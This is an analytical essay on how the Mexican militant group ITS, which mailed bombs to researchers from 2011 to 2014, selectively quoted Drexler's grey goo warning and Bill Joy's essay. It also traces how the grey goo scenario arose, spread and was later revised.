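# How anti-technology militants have used scientists' own risk warnings

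## Who the militants were and what they attacked

On 8 August 2011 a parcel bomb exploded in an office on a campus just outside Mexico City, injuring two academics at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education (Monterrey Tec), a private university. The parcel was addressed to Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist who ran the university's technology-transfer centre, and it looked like notice of an award. Herrera suffered a burst eardrum and burns to his legs. His colleague Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher, took most of the blast in the chest, and metal pierced one of his lungs. Phillips (2012) reported in *Armed resistance*, a feature for *Nature*, that only part of the explosive had gone off. Police thought a full detonation could have destroyed the building.

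The next day a group calling itself Individualidades tendiendo a lo salvaje (ITS) claimed the attack in an online statement of about 5,500 words. English translations of the name include "Individualists Tending toward the Wild" and "Individuals Tending Towards Savagery". ITS (2011) denounced nanotechnology in much of the statement and quoted two American technologists, Eric Drexler and Bill Joy, who had themselves warned that self-copying machines might destroy life on Earth.

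Drexler and Joy had issued catastrophe warnings, which are public statements by people with relevant expertise that a technology could kill very many people or end human life. The presence of such warnings in a bomber's text raises the question of whether they helped move ITS to violence or only supplied respectable reasons for something it would have done anyway. The question also matters to people who issue such warnings now, especially AI researchers who say publicly that their field could end in human extinction. It became a practical matter for them in April 2026, with an attack on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI.

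### The group, its model and its readers

A communiqué is a public statement in which a militant group claims an attack and gives its reasons. ITS issued eight numbered communiqués between April 2011 and March 2014, plus a short note in February 2013. Most are long and footnoted, and the group spends many pages arguing with anarchists, environmentalists and journalists.

In its fourth communiqué, of September 2011, ITS denied that it wanted to wake up the public. It said its texts were for individuals and groups who already shared its outlook or were coming round to it, and who might then take the struggle further. It said it published them openly because it also wanted to criticize ordinary people for their part in the destruction of nature. In its seventh communiqué, of February 2013, ITS said that trying to kill key researchers was the only workable way to bring radical criticism into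 public view, so by its own account the bombs were partly a means of getting the texts read.

Torres-Soriano (2026), in *On the margins of terrorist propaganda*, analysed the group's output from 2011 to 2020 and concluded that ITS wrote propaganda as a performance of hatred, not to persuade anyone. That fits the later texts much better than the early ones. A statement full of referenced quotations from scientists looks like an attempt to convince somebody, even if the intended audience was tiny. Torres-Soriano also finds that ITS first posted on anarchist sites in the hope of winning legitimacy there, or at least attention, and turned to open misanthropy afterwards.

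The group held that modern technology as such, and the civilization that produces it, destroys wild nature and individual freedom. In its first communiqué, ITS conceded that its attacks would not stop progress, and in the fourth it settled for trying to "destabilize and discredit" the advance of technology. It openly targeted people and rejected sabotage of property as a strategy.

ITS modeled itself on Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber. Physics Today's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* (2011) reports that his bombs killed three people and injured many others between 1978 and 1995. In his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski argued that the technological system robs people of freedom and that no reform can fix it. ITS adopted his vocabulary and his practice of sending bombs to university scientists, but dismissed his hope of an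 anti-technology revolution as a fantasy. According to Torres-Soriano, Kaczynski wrote to the group in 2012 and criticized its ideas as naive.

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Most nanotechnology laboratories make very small particles, tubes and coatings, for instance to carry a drug to a tumour. The word also covers a proposal to build machines the size of molecules, and Index on Censorship (2011) described the entire field that way when it covered the Monterrey Tec bombing. Drexler and Joy were warning about these machines. The researchers ITS listed at Monterrey Tec worked on subjects such as composites and materials for medical devices, and neither of the two men ITS injured there was a nanotechnologist by training.

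Drexler, an American engineer, popularized the idea of molecular machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He promoted the technology, but the book also describes the scenario that became known as grey goo, in which tiny self-copying machines multiply without control and consume the living world.

Joy, a computer scientist, co-founded Sun Microsystems, a maker of computers and software. In his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he urged scientists to give up research on the technologies he judged too dangerous. The essay drew so much notice largely because of his standing in the industry.

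### The attacks from April 2011 to March 2014

The Monterrey Tec bombing is the best documented of the attacks. According to AP's *Mexico* (2011), Alfredo Castillo, the attorney general of the State of Mexico, told reporters that a partly destroyed note at the scene identified ITS. For several other attacks, the only evidence besides the group's claim is a press report, and for many there is only the claim.

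| Date | Attack claimed by ITS | Injuries | Support beyond the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Parcel to the head of nanotechnology engineering, Polytechnic University of the Valley of Mexico | A security guard, wounded in the face and eye | Press: Phillips |
| 9 May 2011 | Second bomb at the same university | None | Press: Phillips, who reports that it was defused |
| 8 August 2011 | Parcel to Monterrey Tec | Two academics, one severely | State attorney general: AP |
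| August 2011 | Attempt on Cinvestav, a public research centre, in Irapuato | None | Partial: press report of a device on another date |
| September 2011 | Parcel to a researcher at a campus of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) | None | Press: Phillips |
| September 2011 | Parcel to the director of a farming and forestry institute | None | None found |
| 8 November 2011 | Killing of Ernesto Méndez Salinas, UNAM | One death | None; police blamed common criminals |
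| November 2011 | Parcel to Greenpeace Mexico | None | Press: Phillips |
| November–December 2011 | Parcels to Monterrey Tec and two newspaper directors; a bullet sent to UNAM physicists | None | None found |
| 8 December 2011 | Parcel to the Polytechnic University of Pachuca | A teacher, minor burns | Press: Phillips |
| August 2012 | Parcel to a private institute in Mexico City | None | None; ITS conceded that no news appeared |
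| February 2013 | Parcel to a UNAM nanotechnology researcher in Cuernavaca | None known | By ITS's account, the state governor blamed organized crime |
| 21 February 2013 | Parcel in the postal system | A postal worker | Press reported the blast; officials did not confirm the sender |
| September 2013 | Parcels to two public officials | None | None; ITS conceded that no news appeared |

The 2011 attacks for which there is some independent evidence injured four people and killed nobody. The number injured rises to five if ITS really sent the parcel that injured the postal worker.

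Accounts of the same events differ in small ways, and some wrongly give the date of a claim as the date of the attack. ITS dated its first parcel 14 April 2011, while Torres-Soriano gives 27 April, the day of the first communiqué. *Medidas de Seguridad Mínimas para la Prevención y/o Atención de Atentados* (2011), a Mexican guide for institutions at risk, dates the Monterrey Tec bomb to 9 August, again the day of the claim. ITS and Phillips give different first names for the man the April parcel was addressed to. They also leave it unclear what happened to the May bomb, since ITS wrote as if it had gone off.

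Accounts differ on who opened the parcel at Monterrey Tec. Phillips reports that Armando Herrera asked Aceves to open it. Armando's brother, the physicist Gerardo Herrera Corral, wrote within weeks of the bombing that Armando had opened it himself. Physics Today quoted his essay at length. His account is earlier than Phillips's and he was closer to the victims, but he was not in the room either.

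The Irapuato attempt is less clear. Americas Quarterly's *Rogue Group Attacks Nanotechnology in Mexico*, a blog post from that month, mentions a device that the authorities removed from the National Polytechnic Institute on 9 August. ITS gave 28 August as the date of its attempt at Cinvestav, which is part of that institute. These may be the same device, with one date wrong, or two separate devices.

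AP quoted the May communiqué in its story about the August bomb. It reported that ITS felt no remorse and had wanted guards to carry the parcel to a professor, but did not mention Drexler or Joy.

The most serious claim, the killing of Méndez Salinas, is also among the least believable. He worked at UNAM's Institute of Biotechnology in Cuernavaca, and the publications UNAM lists for him are about rotaviruses and astroviruses, which cause gut infections. Someone shot him in his truck on the evening of 8 November 2011. Justice in Mexico (2011), a project that monitors crime and the courts, wrote a week later that many people suspected robbery and the investigation was still open. It also counted three killings of UNAM professors within a year. One of the other victims came from the same institute.

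ITS did not claim the killing at the time. Its sixth communiqué, of January 2012, listed attacks from August to December 2011, including parcels that hurt no one, but not the killing. ITS first called Méndez Salinas its victim in February 2013, fifteen months after his death, and in the same passage called the police's report of arrests a lie. Torres-Soriano writes that the police investigation attributed the murder to common criminals.

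ITS most likely had nothing to do with the killing. In March 2014 the group wrote that it had claimed its attacks from the beginning, whether or not they worked. That is hard to reconcile with its fifteen months of silence about what would have been its only attack to kill its target. Still, an arrest does not prove guilt, and ITS hinted that it had carried out attacks it never made public.

ITS made a habit of taking credit for other people's crimes. Torres-Soriano reports that the Mexican authorities have recognized only a few actions as the group's work, but the Monterrey Tec bomb and the injuries were real. In August 2014, ITS merged with about a dozen smaller groups under the name Wild Reaction. It went back to its old name about a year later and moved on to celebrating attacks on anyone at all. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2019* still attributed bombs in Mexico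 to the group.

### Why Mexico

Mexico was an unlikely place for a campaign against nanotechnology. Phillips knew of no other developing country with a comparable string of anti-technology attacks, and attributed those in Mexico to a combination of several trends.

One was investment in nanotechnology, which the Mexican government named a strategic sector in 2002. Dozens of public research institutes then signed agreements with foreign institutions, companies and the military, and many opened graduate courses. Guillermo Foladori, an anthropologist who studied nanotechnology's growth in Latin America, told Phillips that Monterrey Tec was the most important university in the field. The investment was heavy for a developing country but not by the standards of the leading countries. A rough measure of the gap is the number of US patents in all fields in 2010, which Americas Quarterly put at 101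 for Mexico and 11,671 for South Korea. ITS thought it had a better chance of disrupting technology in a country that was still only half industrialized.

The bombs do not seem to have frightened students away. Miguel Méndez Rojas, who coordinated nanotechnology at the University of the Americas Puebla, said national enrolment in the subject rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012. Campuses introduced bag checks, sniffer dogs and evacuation drills. At least ten campuses received bomb threats from ITS or imitators.

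The bombings also took place during a period of widespread violence in Mexico. The wars with the drug gangs had killed around 55,000 people since 2006, and human-rights groups accused soldiers and police of torture, secret detention and unlawful killings. In July 2012 huge crowds marched in Mexico City over alleged fraud in the presidential election. Méndez Rojas told Phillips that nobody could understand the bombings without considering this climate, along with poverty, poor schooling and widespread ignorance of science. The climate only partly explains the bombings, because hardly any of Mexico's violence was directed at laboratories, but it helps explain why a group could claim responsibility for a stranger's murder and find newspapers willing to print the claim.

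The militants chose laboratories for ideological reasons. Mexican intelligence services told Phillips that eco-anarchist groups had existed in the country for about a decade and began by blowing up bank machines. Around 2008 some of them took up anarcho-primitivism, the view that industrial civilization is destroying the environment and must be dismantled. The Californian writer Derrick Jensen strongly influenced them. ITS rejected the labels "anarchist" and "primitivist", but it came out of these circles and at first published through them. Mexican scientists faced other threats too. In the autumn of 2011 arsonists attacked two laboratories at Cinvestav, one of which worked on genetically modified crops. Phillips does not attribute the fires to ITS.

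Nanotechnology also had peaceful opponents in Mexico. The ETC Group, a small Canadian non-profit with an office in Mexico City, wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research and had used the grey goo scenario in its own warnings. Its Latin America director, Silvia Ribeiro, wrote a weekly column in the national newspaper *La Jornada*. She condemned the bombings and told Phillips that they helped nanotechnology by reducing the debate to a choice between "nanotech or the bomb". Some Mexican researchers still blamed ETC for stoking fear.

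So a Mexican militant in 2011 could have come across grey goo without reading Drexler's book. But the intelligence services believed the bombers were mostly young and well educated, because their communiqués often referred to English-language texts that had probably never been published in Spanish.

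## What Drexler and Joy warned of, and how the grey goo warning was revised

Drexler wrote about replicators, machines that can build copies of themselves, in two places in *Engines of Creation*. In "Engines of Abundance", he calculated how fast they could multiply and presented this mostly as good news. He described grey goo seven chapters later, in "Engines of Destruction".

### The calculation

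Drexler imagined machines, which he named assemblers, that would build things by putting reactive molecules in exactly the right place. A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram. Drexler proposed having the assemblers make more assemblers first.

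He estimated that a replicator, including a simple computer to run it, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, which is about what a bacterium needs in good conditions. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in that time, but every copy starts copying too, so the population doubles 36 times:

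2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is about 68.7 billion machines from one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a technical survey, reprinted the passage.

If the replicators are mostly carbon, 68.7 billion of them weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. Drexler reached his frightening figures by letting the doubling continue. On the same assumptions, the replicators weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38.

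No real replicator could keep copying itself at that rate. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and he noted that the chemicals would run out long before the copying reached that scale. The calculation also assumes that every atom arrives in a form the machine can use, which might be true in a prepared bath but not in a forest. It leaves out the large amount of energy needed to break and make chemical bonds, and the heat that the process would give off. Finally, it assumes perfect copying. If a replicator misplaced one atom in a billion, it would make one mistake per copy on average, and only about 37% of the copies would be flawless.

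Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimated how fast replicators could consume the living world if converting each kilogram took about 100 megajoules. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months. Faster ones would warm it more, so people could detect them sooner. Freitas also thought replicators would be hard to build, though he did not call them impossible.

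In the book, Drexler used the calculation to make an argument about manufacturing, and went on to describe assemblers growing a rocket engine in a vat. He added that people would soon have to worry about controlling fast replicators, but the calculation does not show whether a replicator could survive outside the vat.

### The warning in "Engines of Destruction"

Drexler's passage on grey goo takes up only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, an online explainer. Drexler argued that designed machines might outcompete living things. Artificial plants with leaves no better than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real plants and cover the planet in inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought such replicators could easily be too tough, small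 and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation".

Drexler used the name "grey goo" to make the point that something able to wipe out life might still be duller than crabgrass. The stuff would not have to be grey or gooey. He concluded that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers.

Drexler thought engineers could avoid those accidents. In the letter that opens the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he pointed out that the original book had explained why sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials, which would make them "useful but harmless". He also proposed an active shield of defensive nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the planet, to guard against badly designed or hostile replicators.

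Drexler wanted people to build the technology he was warning about. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Drexler (2004) wrote that he had feared the public would be too dazzled by the benefits, such as cures for cancer, to think about the dangers, so he had sketched a worst case to make readers consider both.

### Joy's argument

Joy read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and came away feeling good about nanotechnology. He raised its ethical problems in a 1989 talk, but physicists then convinced him that it might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, circuits with single molecules as their components, had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and was dismayed at how little he remembered of the chapters on danger.

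In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) thought that somebody would quite likely make the first assembler within 20 years. This prediction went far beyond his evidence, which was about circuits made of molecules, not machines that build things out of molecules. Nobody had made an assembler by the end of 2020.

Joy's essay deals with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these technologies were worse than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, mainly because their products can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many", so a small accident could grow into a large one.

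Joy also worried about who could get hold of the new technologies. A nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but the new technologies were being developed for sale by companies that faced competitive pressure and had no financial reason to publicize the dangers.

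This argument is much stronger for genetics than for nanotechnology. Joy feared that genetic engineering could produce a man-made plague. Pathogens already copy themselves, and biologists already know how to alter them. For nanotechnology, he had to assume that self-replicating machines could be built. He quoted Drexler's passage at length, then added in his own words that grey goo would be a depressing end to the human adventure and could come from "a simple laboratory accident". A reader could easily take this sentence for Drexler's because it follows the quotation so closely.

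Joy had first become uneasy about intelligent machines, though, and they take up much of the essay. In 1998 he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that humans would become robots or merge with them, and he took the prediction seriously because he respected Kurzweil's record. Joy estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough to make an intelligent robot possible. Once such a robot existed, he thought, it would be only a small step to robots that could make improved copies of themselves.

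Joy drew on Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist, to describe what might happen next. Moravec argued that species rarely survive encounters with superior competitors. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems displaced nearly all of South America's marsupials. He argued that robotic industries in a completely free market would similarly displace people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Joy also found some merit in a passage, which turned out to be Kaczynski's, about people drifting into such dependence on machines that they could not switch them off. He doubted that copying one's mind into a machine to escape death would leave the result human.

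Joy designed computer chips, and he was uncomfortable that he might be helping to make the tools that would replace his own species. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and noted that even Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving.

### Relinquishment

Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous research, which he called "relinquishment", after ruling out the alternatives. He argued that colonizing space would leave most people behind, and that the dangers would probably follow the colonists. Drexler's shield might attack the living world it was supposed to protect, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. Joy thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He concluded that the remaining option was to limit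 development, and therefore the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy modelled his proposal on the US decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and on the 1972 and 1993 conventions that banned biological and chemical weapons. He wanted governments and inspectors to verify compliance for the new technologies in a similar way, but on an unprecedented scale. He expected resistance from companies with trade secrets and from people who valued their privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary.

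The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union joined it and still ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which the treaty provided no inspectors to detect. Joy admitted that his three technologies would be even harder to police, because their military and commercial uses are hard to separate.

### The replies to Joy

The essay received press coverage before it went on sale. In a newspaper report that March, Markoff (2000) described Joy as "an unlikely prophet" who had departed from his industry's habitual optimism.

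John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that people had heard similar predictions before. In the 1950s, futurists promised a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse, and neither arrived. Brown and Duguid thought both camps had overlooked society, which slows, redirects and sometimes rejects inventions. Their argument is a good answer to Joy's timetable but a weaker answer to his request for caution, because caution is one of the ways society redirects inventions.

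Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, denied that assemblers could work. He described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would stick to a tiny robot arm and so could not be released in the right place. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Drexler, who was not a neutral judge, said their published exchange in 2003 showed that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. Living cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself. The dispute was over whether hard, dry, engineered machinery could do the same, and neither man could settle that without building some.

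Other scientists found the debate irrelevant to their work. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told the journalist Stephen Phillips (not the Phillips who covered the Mexican bombings) for *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* (2003) that nobody had demonstrated a self-replicating machine in the laboratory and that many in the field were not trying to. She was far more interested in whether nanoparticles were toxic, and wanted about 10% of nanotechnology funding to be spent on studying this.

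### How the scare spread

Writing in March 2003, Stephen Phillips dated the backlash against nanotechnology from Joy's essay. The scenario was already changing as it was retold. Phillips had Joy warning of "hordes of mutant nanoparticles", but Joy had written about replicating assemblers. Nanoparticles are very small pieces of matter and cannot copy themselves. Confusing the two makes a laboratory that produces coatings look like a threat to life on Earth.

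Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, reached a much bigger audience than *Wired*. As University of Toronto Magazine summarizes it, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) attributed the bout of "nano-angst" at the time to the novel. It complained that the public did not distinguish between kinds of nanotechnology, but conceded that scientists of all sorts had happily put the label on their grant proposals.

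Two months after the novel, the ETC Group published *The Big Down* (2003), an 80-page report that divided the field into four steps of rising risk, from the bulk production of nanoparticles through tiny components and molecular manufacturing to grey goo and living machines. The group demanded an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It argued that molecular manufacturing must not go ahead "even in the laboratory" until society had understood and assessed it.

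ETC Group was ambivalent about grey goo and wanted the attention it attracted without having to defend it. According to the Taipei Times (2003), the group's director, Pat Mooney, was not particularly worried about grey goo. He was more afraid of what he called green goo, meaning uncontrollable microorganisms altered with nanotechnology. Yet ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003), from the same winter, called grey goo a "plausible" outcome of nanotechnology. That summer, the group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) accused industry of using the scenario as a straw man so that it could ignore the toxicity of nanoparticles. A few pages later, the report said that some German research had brought Drexler's nightmare "a little closer".

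At the end of April 2003 Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology, and British tabloids put grey goo on their front pages. Newspapers reported that he had been reading ETC Group's *The Big Down*. The group had not spoken to him, and it protested in *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* that only four of the report's 80 pages dealt with grey goo. Scientists and politicians ridiculed Charles anyway, and one member of parliament advised him to stick to architecture. Charles wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004 that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet.

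Within seventeen years, a short passage in Drexler's book had led to a bestseller and a royal controversy. Joy took the danger seriously and quoted the text accurately. Crichton wanted to write a thriller, ETC wanted regulation, and the newspapers were drawn to the funny name and the prince's involvement. Most people who heard of grey goo in 2003 probably didn't hear that Drexler's warning assumed nobody had prepared, or that he thought sensible designs would be harmless.

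### The 2004 revision

Drexler had dropped the free-floating replicator long before. His 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* describes desktop-sized systems for molecular manufacturing, which he found simpler and more efficient. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, explained the change in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*.

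*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) had already described a machine containing many small fabricators that stay in place. They make tiny parts, which other machinery joins into progressively larger pieces to form a finished product. That product can be another nanofactory, so the design keeps the doubling described in *Engines of Creation*. But the factory cannot copy itself in the wild. It needs power, prepared chemicals and instructions, and it cannot move about, run on natural materials or mutate gradually as organisms do. Drexler wished he had started describing the technology this way sooner, because readers would then have pictured a bulky object with a fan and rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer.

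The paper's case against grey goo therefore rests on incentives. Nobody who wants cheap goods has a reason to build a free-living replicator if the factory is easier to build and works better.

Drexler gave up the assumption that molecular manufacturing would depend on swarms of tiny self-copying machines. Without them, most of the accident risk disappeared, since a manufacturer would no longer be working with anything capable of escaping. In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press release for the paper, he still said that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, although nobody could build one with the tools of the time. He and Phoenix accepted that somebody might eventually make one on purpose, with great difficulty, and they wanted a ban on building one. They were more worried about large quantities of powerful weapons that do not replicate. Freitas (2006),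 in *Molecular Manufacturing*, still treated release by a malicious person or a careless hobbyist as a danger.

Drexler also did not apologize for giving the warning. He thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. He did regret the catchy name, and he suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice.

Drexler's larger complaint was that grey goo had become an "obsolete distraction". He thought the chief danger was how people would choose to use powerful technologies in a world of economic and military competition, and that hardly anyone was discussing it. He also believed that the scare had harmed research. By his account, scientists who made particles and coatings could not deliver the extraordinary advances people expected from nanotechnology and did not want to be blamed for the dangers people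 feared, so they dismissed the whole idea as nonsense. The organizers of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, then excluded molecular manufacturing from their programme entirely.

This account is probably partly true, but Drexler gave it after losing the funding argument, and some of his opponents had technical objections too. He also blamed the scare on a misreading of his book. Popular versions did leave out his safeguards, but this explanation understates his own responsibility, because he had written that artificial bacteria could turn the biosphere to dust within days and had warned about accidents.

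### Where the scenario stands

Nobody has built a machine that copies itself using material from the natural environment, except by starting with living cells. Nobody has built a nanofactory either. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which studied nanotechnology for the British government, reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such replicators were possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the analysis in *Nanosystems*. It accepted that one could calculate the error rates, speed and efficiency of molecular manufacturing in theory, but not predict them with confidence, and it recommended experiments. Drexler welcomed this as a milestone, though the committee had said only that the matter was undecided.

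A decade later, in a conversation with the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler still had to ask people not to confuse the manufacturing systems in *Engines of Creation* with the later ones in *Nanosystems*.

No known physical law rules out grey goo, but it remains a remote possibility. An accident of the kind Joy described would require a replicator that nobody knows how to make. Nobody knew how in 2011 either, in the Mexican laboratories or anywhere else.

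### How far the correction travelled

The correction got some coverage. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, published its release *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) with a list of outlets that had picked up the story, including the BBC. Some of them garbled it. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, warning that it could produce powerful weapons. The Institute of Physics had added to the confusion with a headline about slaying myths, which suggested that the danger had never been real.

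The scare probably reached far more people than the correction, though nobody seems to have measured either audience. A bestselling novelist, a prince and the tabloids publicized the scare, while the correction appeared in a physics journal and got a few days of science news coverage. Readers of the correction also had to follow a distinction between machines that can copy themselves and machines that can do so unaided. ITS cited the original scenario in August 2011, seven years after Drexler had called it obsolete.

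## How the communiqués quoted scientists

ITS cited no scientist's warning in its first two communiqués. In the first, from April 2011, it predicted machines that would build, repair and copy other machines, but didn't attribute the idea to anyone. In the third, dated 9 August 2011, ITS claimed the Monterrey Tec bombing and cited, with footnotes, Drexler and Joy, as well as a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a neuroscientist. The passage on Drexler and Joy takes up about 700 of the communiqué's 5,500 words.

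Drexler and Joy wrote in English, ITS quoted them in Spanish, and the website War on Society translated the quotations back into English. Some odd phrases may come from translators, so cuts and inserted words are better evidence of what ITS wanted from a text. Because the English translator marked several insertions as the translator's own, the unmarked ones in the Drexler quotations were probably in the Spanish version.

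### Drexler, with the bottle removed

ITS promised its readers Drexler's "own words" and gave them two passages from *Engines of Creation*. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* later reprinted the original wording of the passage on the biosphere, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* later reprinted that of the calculation.

| Drexler, 1986 | ITS, 2011 |
|---|---|
| Artificial "plants" with leaves like solar cells could crowd out real plants | "[Nano] self-assembly based on early replicators" could do so |
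| Tough omnivorous "bacteria" could out-compete real ones | The same, with "[nano]" inserted before "bacteria" |
| Replicators could be too tough and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation" | Left out |
| The first replicator is "floating in a bottle of chemicals" | Left out |
| The copies would outweigh the Sun and planets if the chemicals did not run out long before | The copies would outweigh the Sun and planets |

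The misquotation in the first row is probably accidental. Someone seems to have run two of Drexler's sentences together into one that makes little sense, in which self-assembly fills the world with inedible leaves.

The word "nano" appears in brackets five times. Drexler was writing about nanomachines, so the insertions are not false, but they link his 1986 thought experiment to the name Mexican universities were using for courses on composites and coatings.

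The omission of the bottle of chemicals matters more. Drexler mentioned it at both ends of his calculation, but ITS started quoting after the first mention and stopped before the second, so readers of the communiqué could not tell that the copying would stop when the chemicals ran out. ITS also reversed the order of the two passages. It moved the arithmetic from a chapter on manufacturing to directly after the passage about the biosphere turning to dust, where it seems to show how quickly the world would end.

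ITS left out the condition about preparation, which appears in the next sentence after its quotation ends. Joy quoted that sentence in full in the essay ITS also cited. Unless the group was working from abridged translations, both of its sources included the condition.

ITS paraphrased scientists less accurately than it quoted them. In its account, a "highly shaken" Drexler described billions of nanoparticles copying themselves "voluntarily" until intelligent nanomachines ruled a grey Earth. Drexler's tone was dry, and his replicators had no will. ITS also confused replicators with nanoparticles, as newspapers had in 2003.

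ITS then called all this a "realistic scenario". Drexler had written about what the laws of physics would allow replicators to do. Calling the scenario realistic is a claim about how likely it is, and ITS supported that claim only with Drexler's reputation. It cited the 1986 book and nothing later, so its readers did not learn that Drexler had revised the warning in 2004, though ITS may not have known this either.

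### The value of a warning from the other side

ITS explained why it quoted Drexler in particular. It wrote that the scenario "was not invented by we who are opposed to technological progress" but came, surprisingly, from one of the best scientists in the history of the United States.

The communiqués appealed to admissions against interest, which are statements that carry extra weight because they go against the speaker's own position or advantage. A chemist who says her employer's pill causes strokes is more believable than a rival company that says the same. ITS needed this credibility because few people would trust a bomber's claims about molecular engineering.

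The rule is sensible, but it mostly helps establish that a speaker is sincere. Drexler was sincere, but he was still speculating about machines that nobody had built. It is also doubtful that the warning went far against his interest. He wanted readers to take molecular machines seriously and prepare for them, and saying that they could consume the biosphere made them seem important. ITS compensated for this weak evidence by exaggerating his standing. Drexler is known for one popular book and one technical one, and no ordinary ranking would put him among the greatest American scientists.

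If ITS gives weight to admissions against interest, it should give Drexler's 2004 revision at least as much weight as his original warning. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, announced a paper in which Drexler "admits" that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. He was playing down the grey goo scenario that made him famous, and so speaking against his own earlier position.

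ITS accepted scientists' warnings but explained away their reassurances, so no expert could have told the group anything that counted against it. Earlier in the same communiqué, it had dismissed scientists' stated reasons for doing research. ITS wrote that scientists claim to want to help humanity, but that most of them are really pursuing "surrogate activities", Kaczynski's term for artificial goals that people take up to fill a psychological need.

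The appeal persuaded at least one journalist. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* had reported that scientists considered grey goo pure science fiction, and had compared ITS's ideas to Crichton's novel. In io9's *Terrorists attack nanotechnology labs with bombs* (2011), the writer replied that the group's claims rested on statements by scientists, not novelists. This was a fair correction, but it doesn't make the statements science. Drexler, an engineer, was speculating in his two paragraphs, though with some chemistry behind the speculation. io9 also named Drexler and Joy as major reasons for ITS's beliefs, which a list of citations can't establish.

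### Joy as a repentant engineer

ITS was more careful with Joy's wording. The lines it took from him, on the difference between a bomb that explodes once and a robot that multiplies, and on grey goo escaping through a laboratory accident, stay close to his English. Probably the most serious change is that the "Oops" Joy put after the sentence about the accident appears inside it.

ITS misrepresented Joy himself, introducing him as a scientist who had realized that he was "an engineer of the destruction of Wild Nature". Joy had only worried that his work might one day help to replace the human species. Near the end of the essay he wrote that he felt a deeper sense of responsibility, "not for the work I have already done", but for the work he might still do. He also wrote that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably, a view ITS gave its readers no hint of.

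ITS called Joy "another one" of the scientists who had seen the danger, which presented him as a second expert source on grey goo. But he was hardly independent of Drexler. His account of the scenario consists of Drexler's paragraph and a few sentences about it, and he described himself as a generalist in the field. On rereading Drexler, he did find some of the proposed safeguards naive and thought the dangers greater than Drexler had, but he offered no new evidence about whether replicators could survive outdoors.

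ITS also quoted Joy's proposal for relinquishment, fairly accurately, but rejected it. The group wrote that Joy had not analysed the fact that technology never stops, and that if some scientists resigned on moral grounds, others would carry on. Joy had in fact spent several pages on how governments and scientists might enforce relinquishment. His answers may be too weak, but ITS did not tell its readers about them.

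### From Kaczynski to Joy and back

The communiqué's strangest use of Joy depends on a passage from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which had reached ITS through two technologists.

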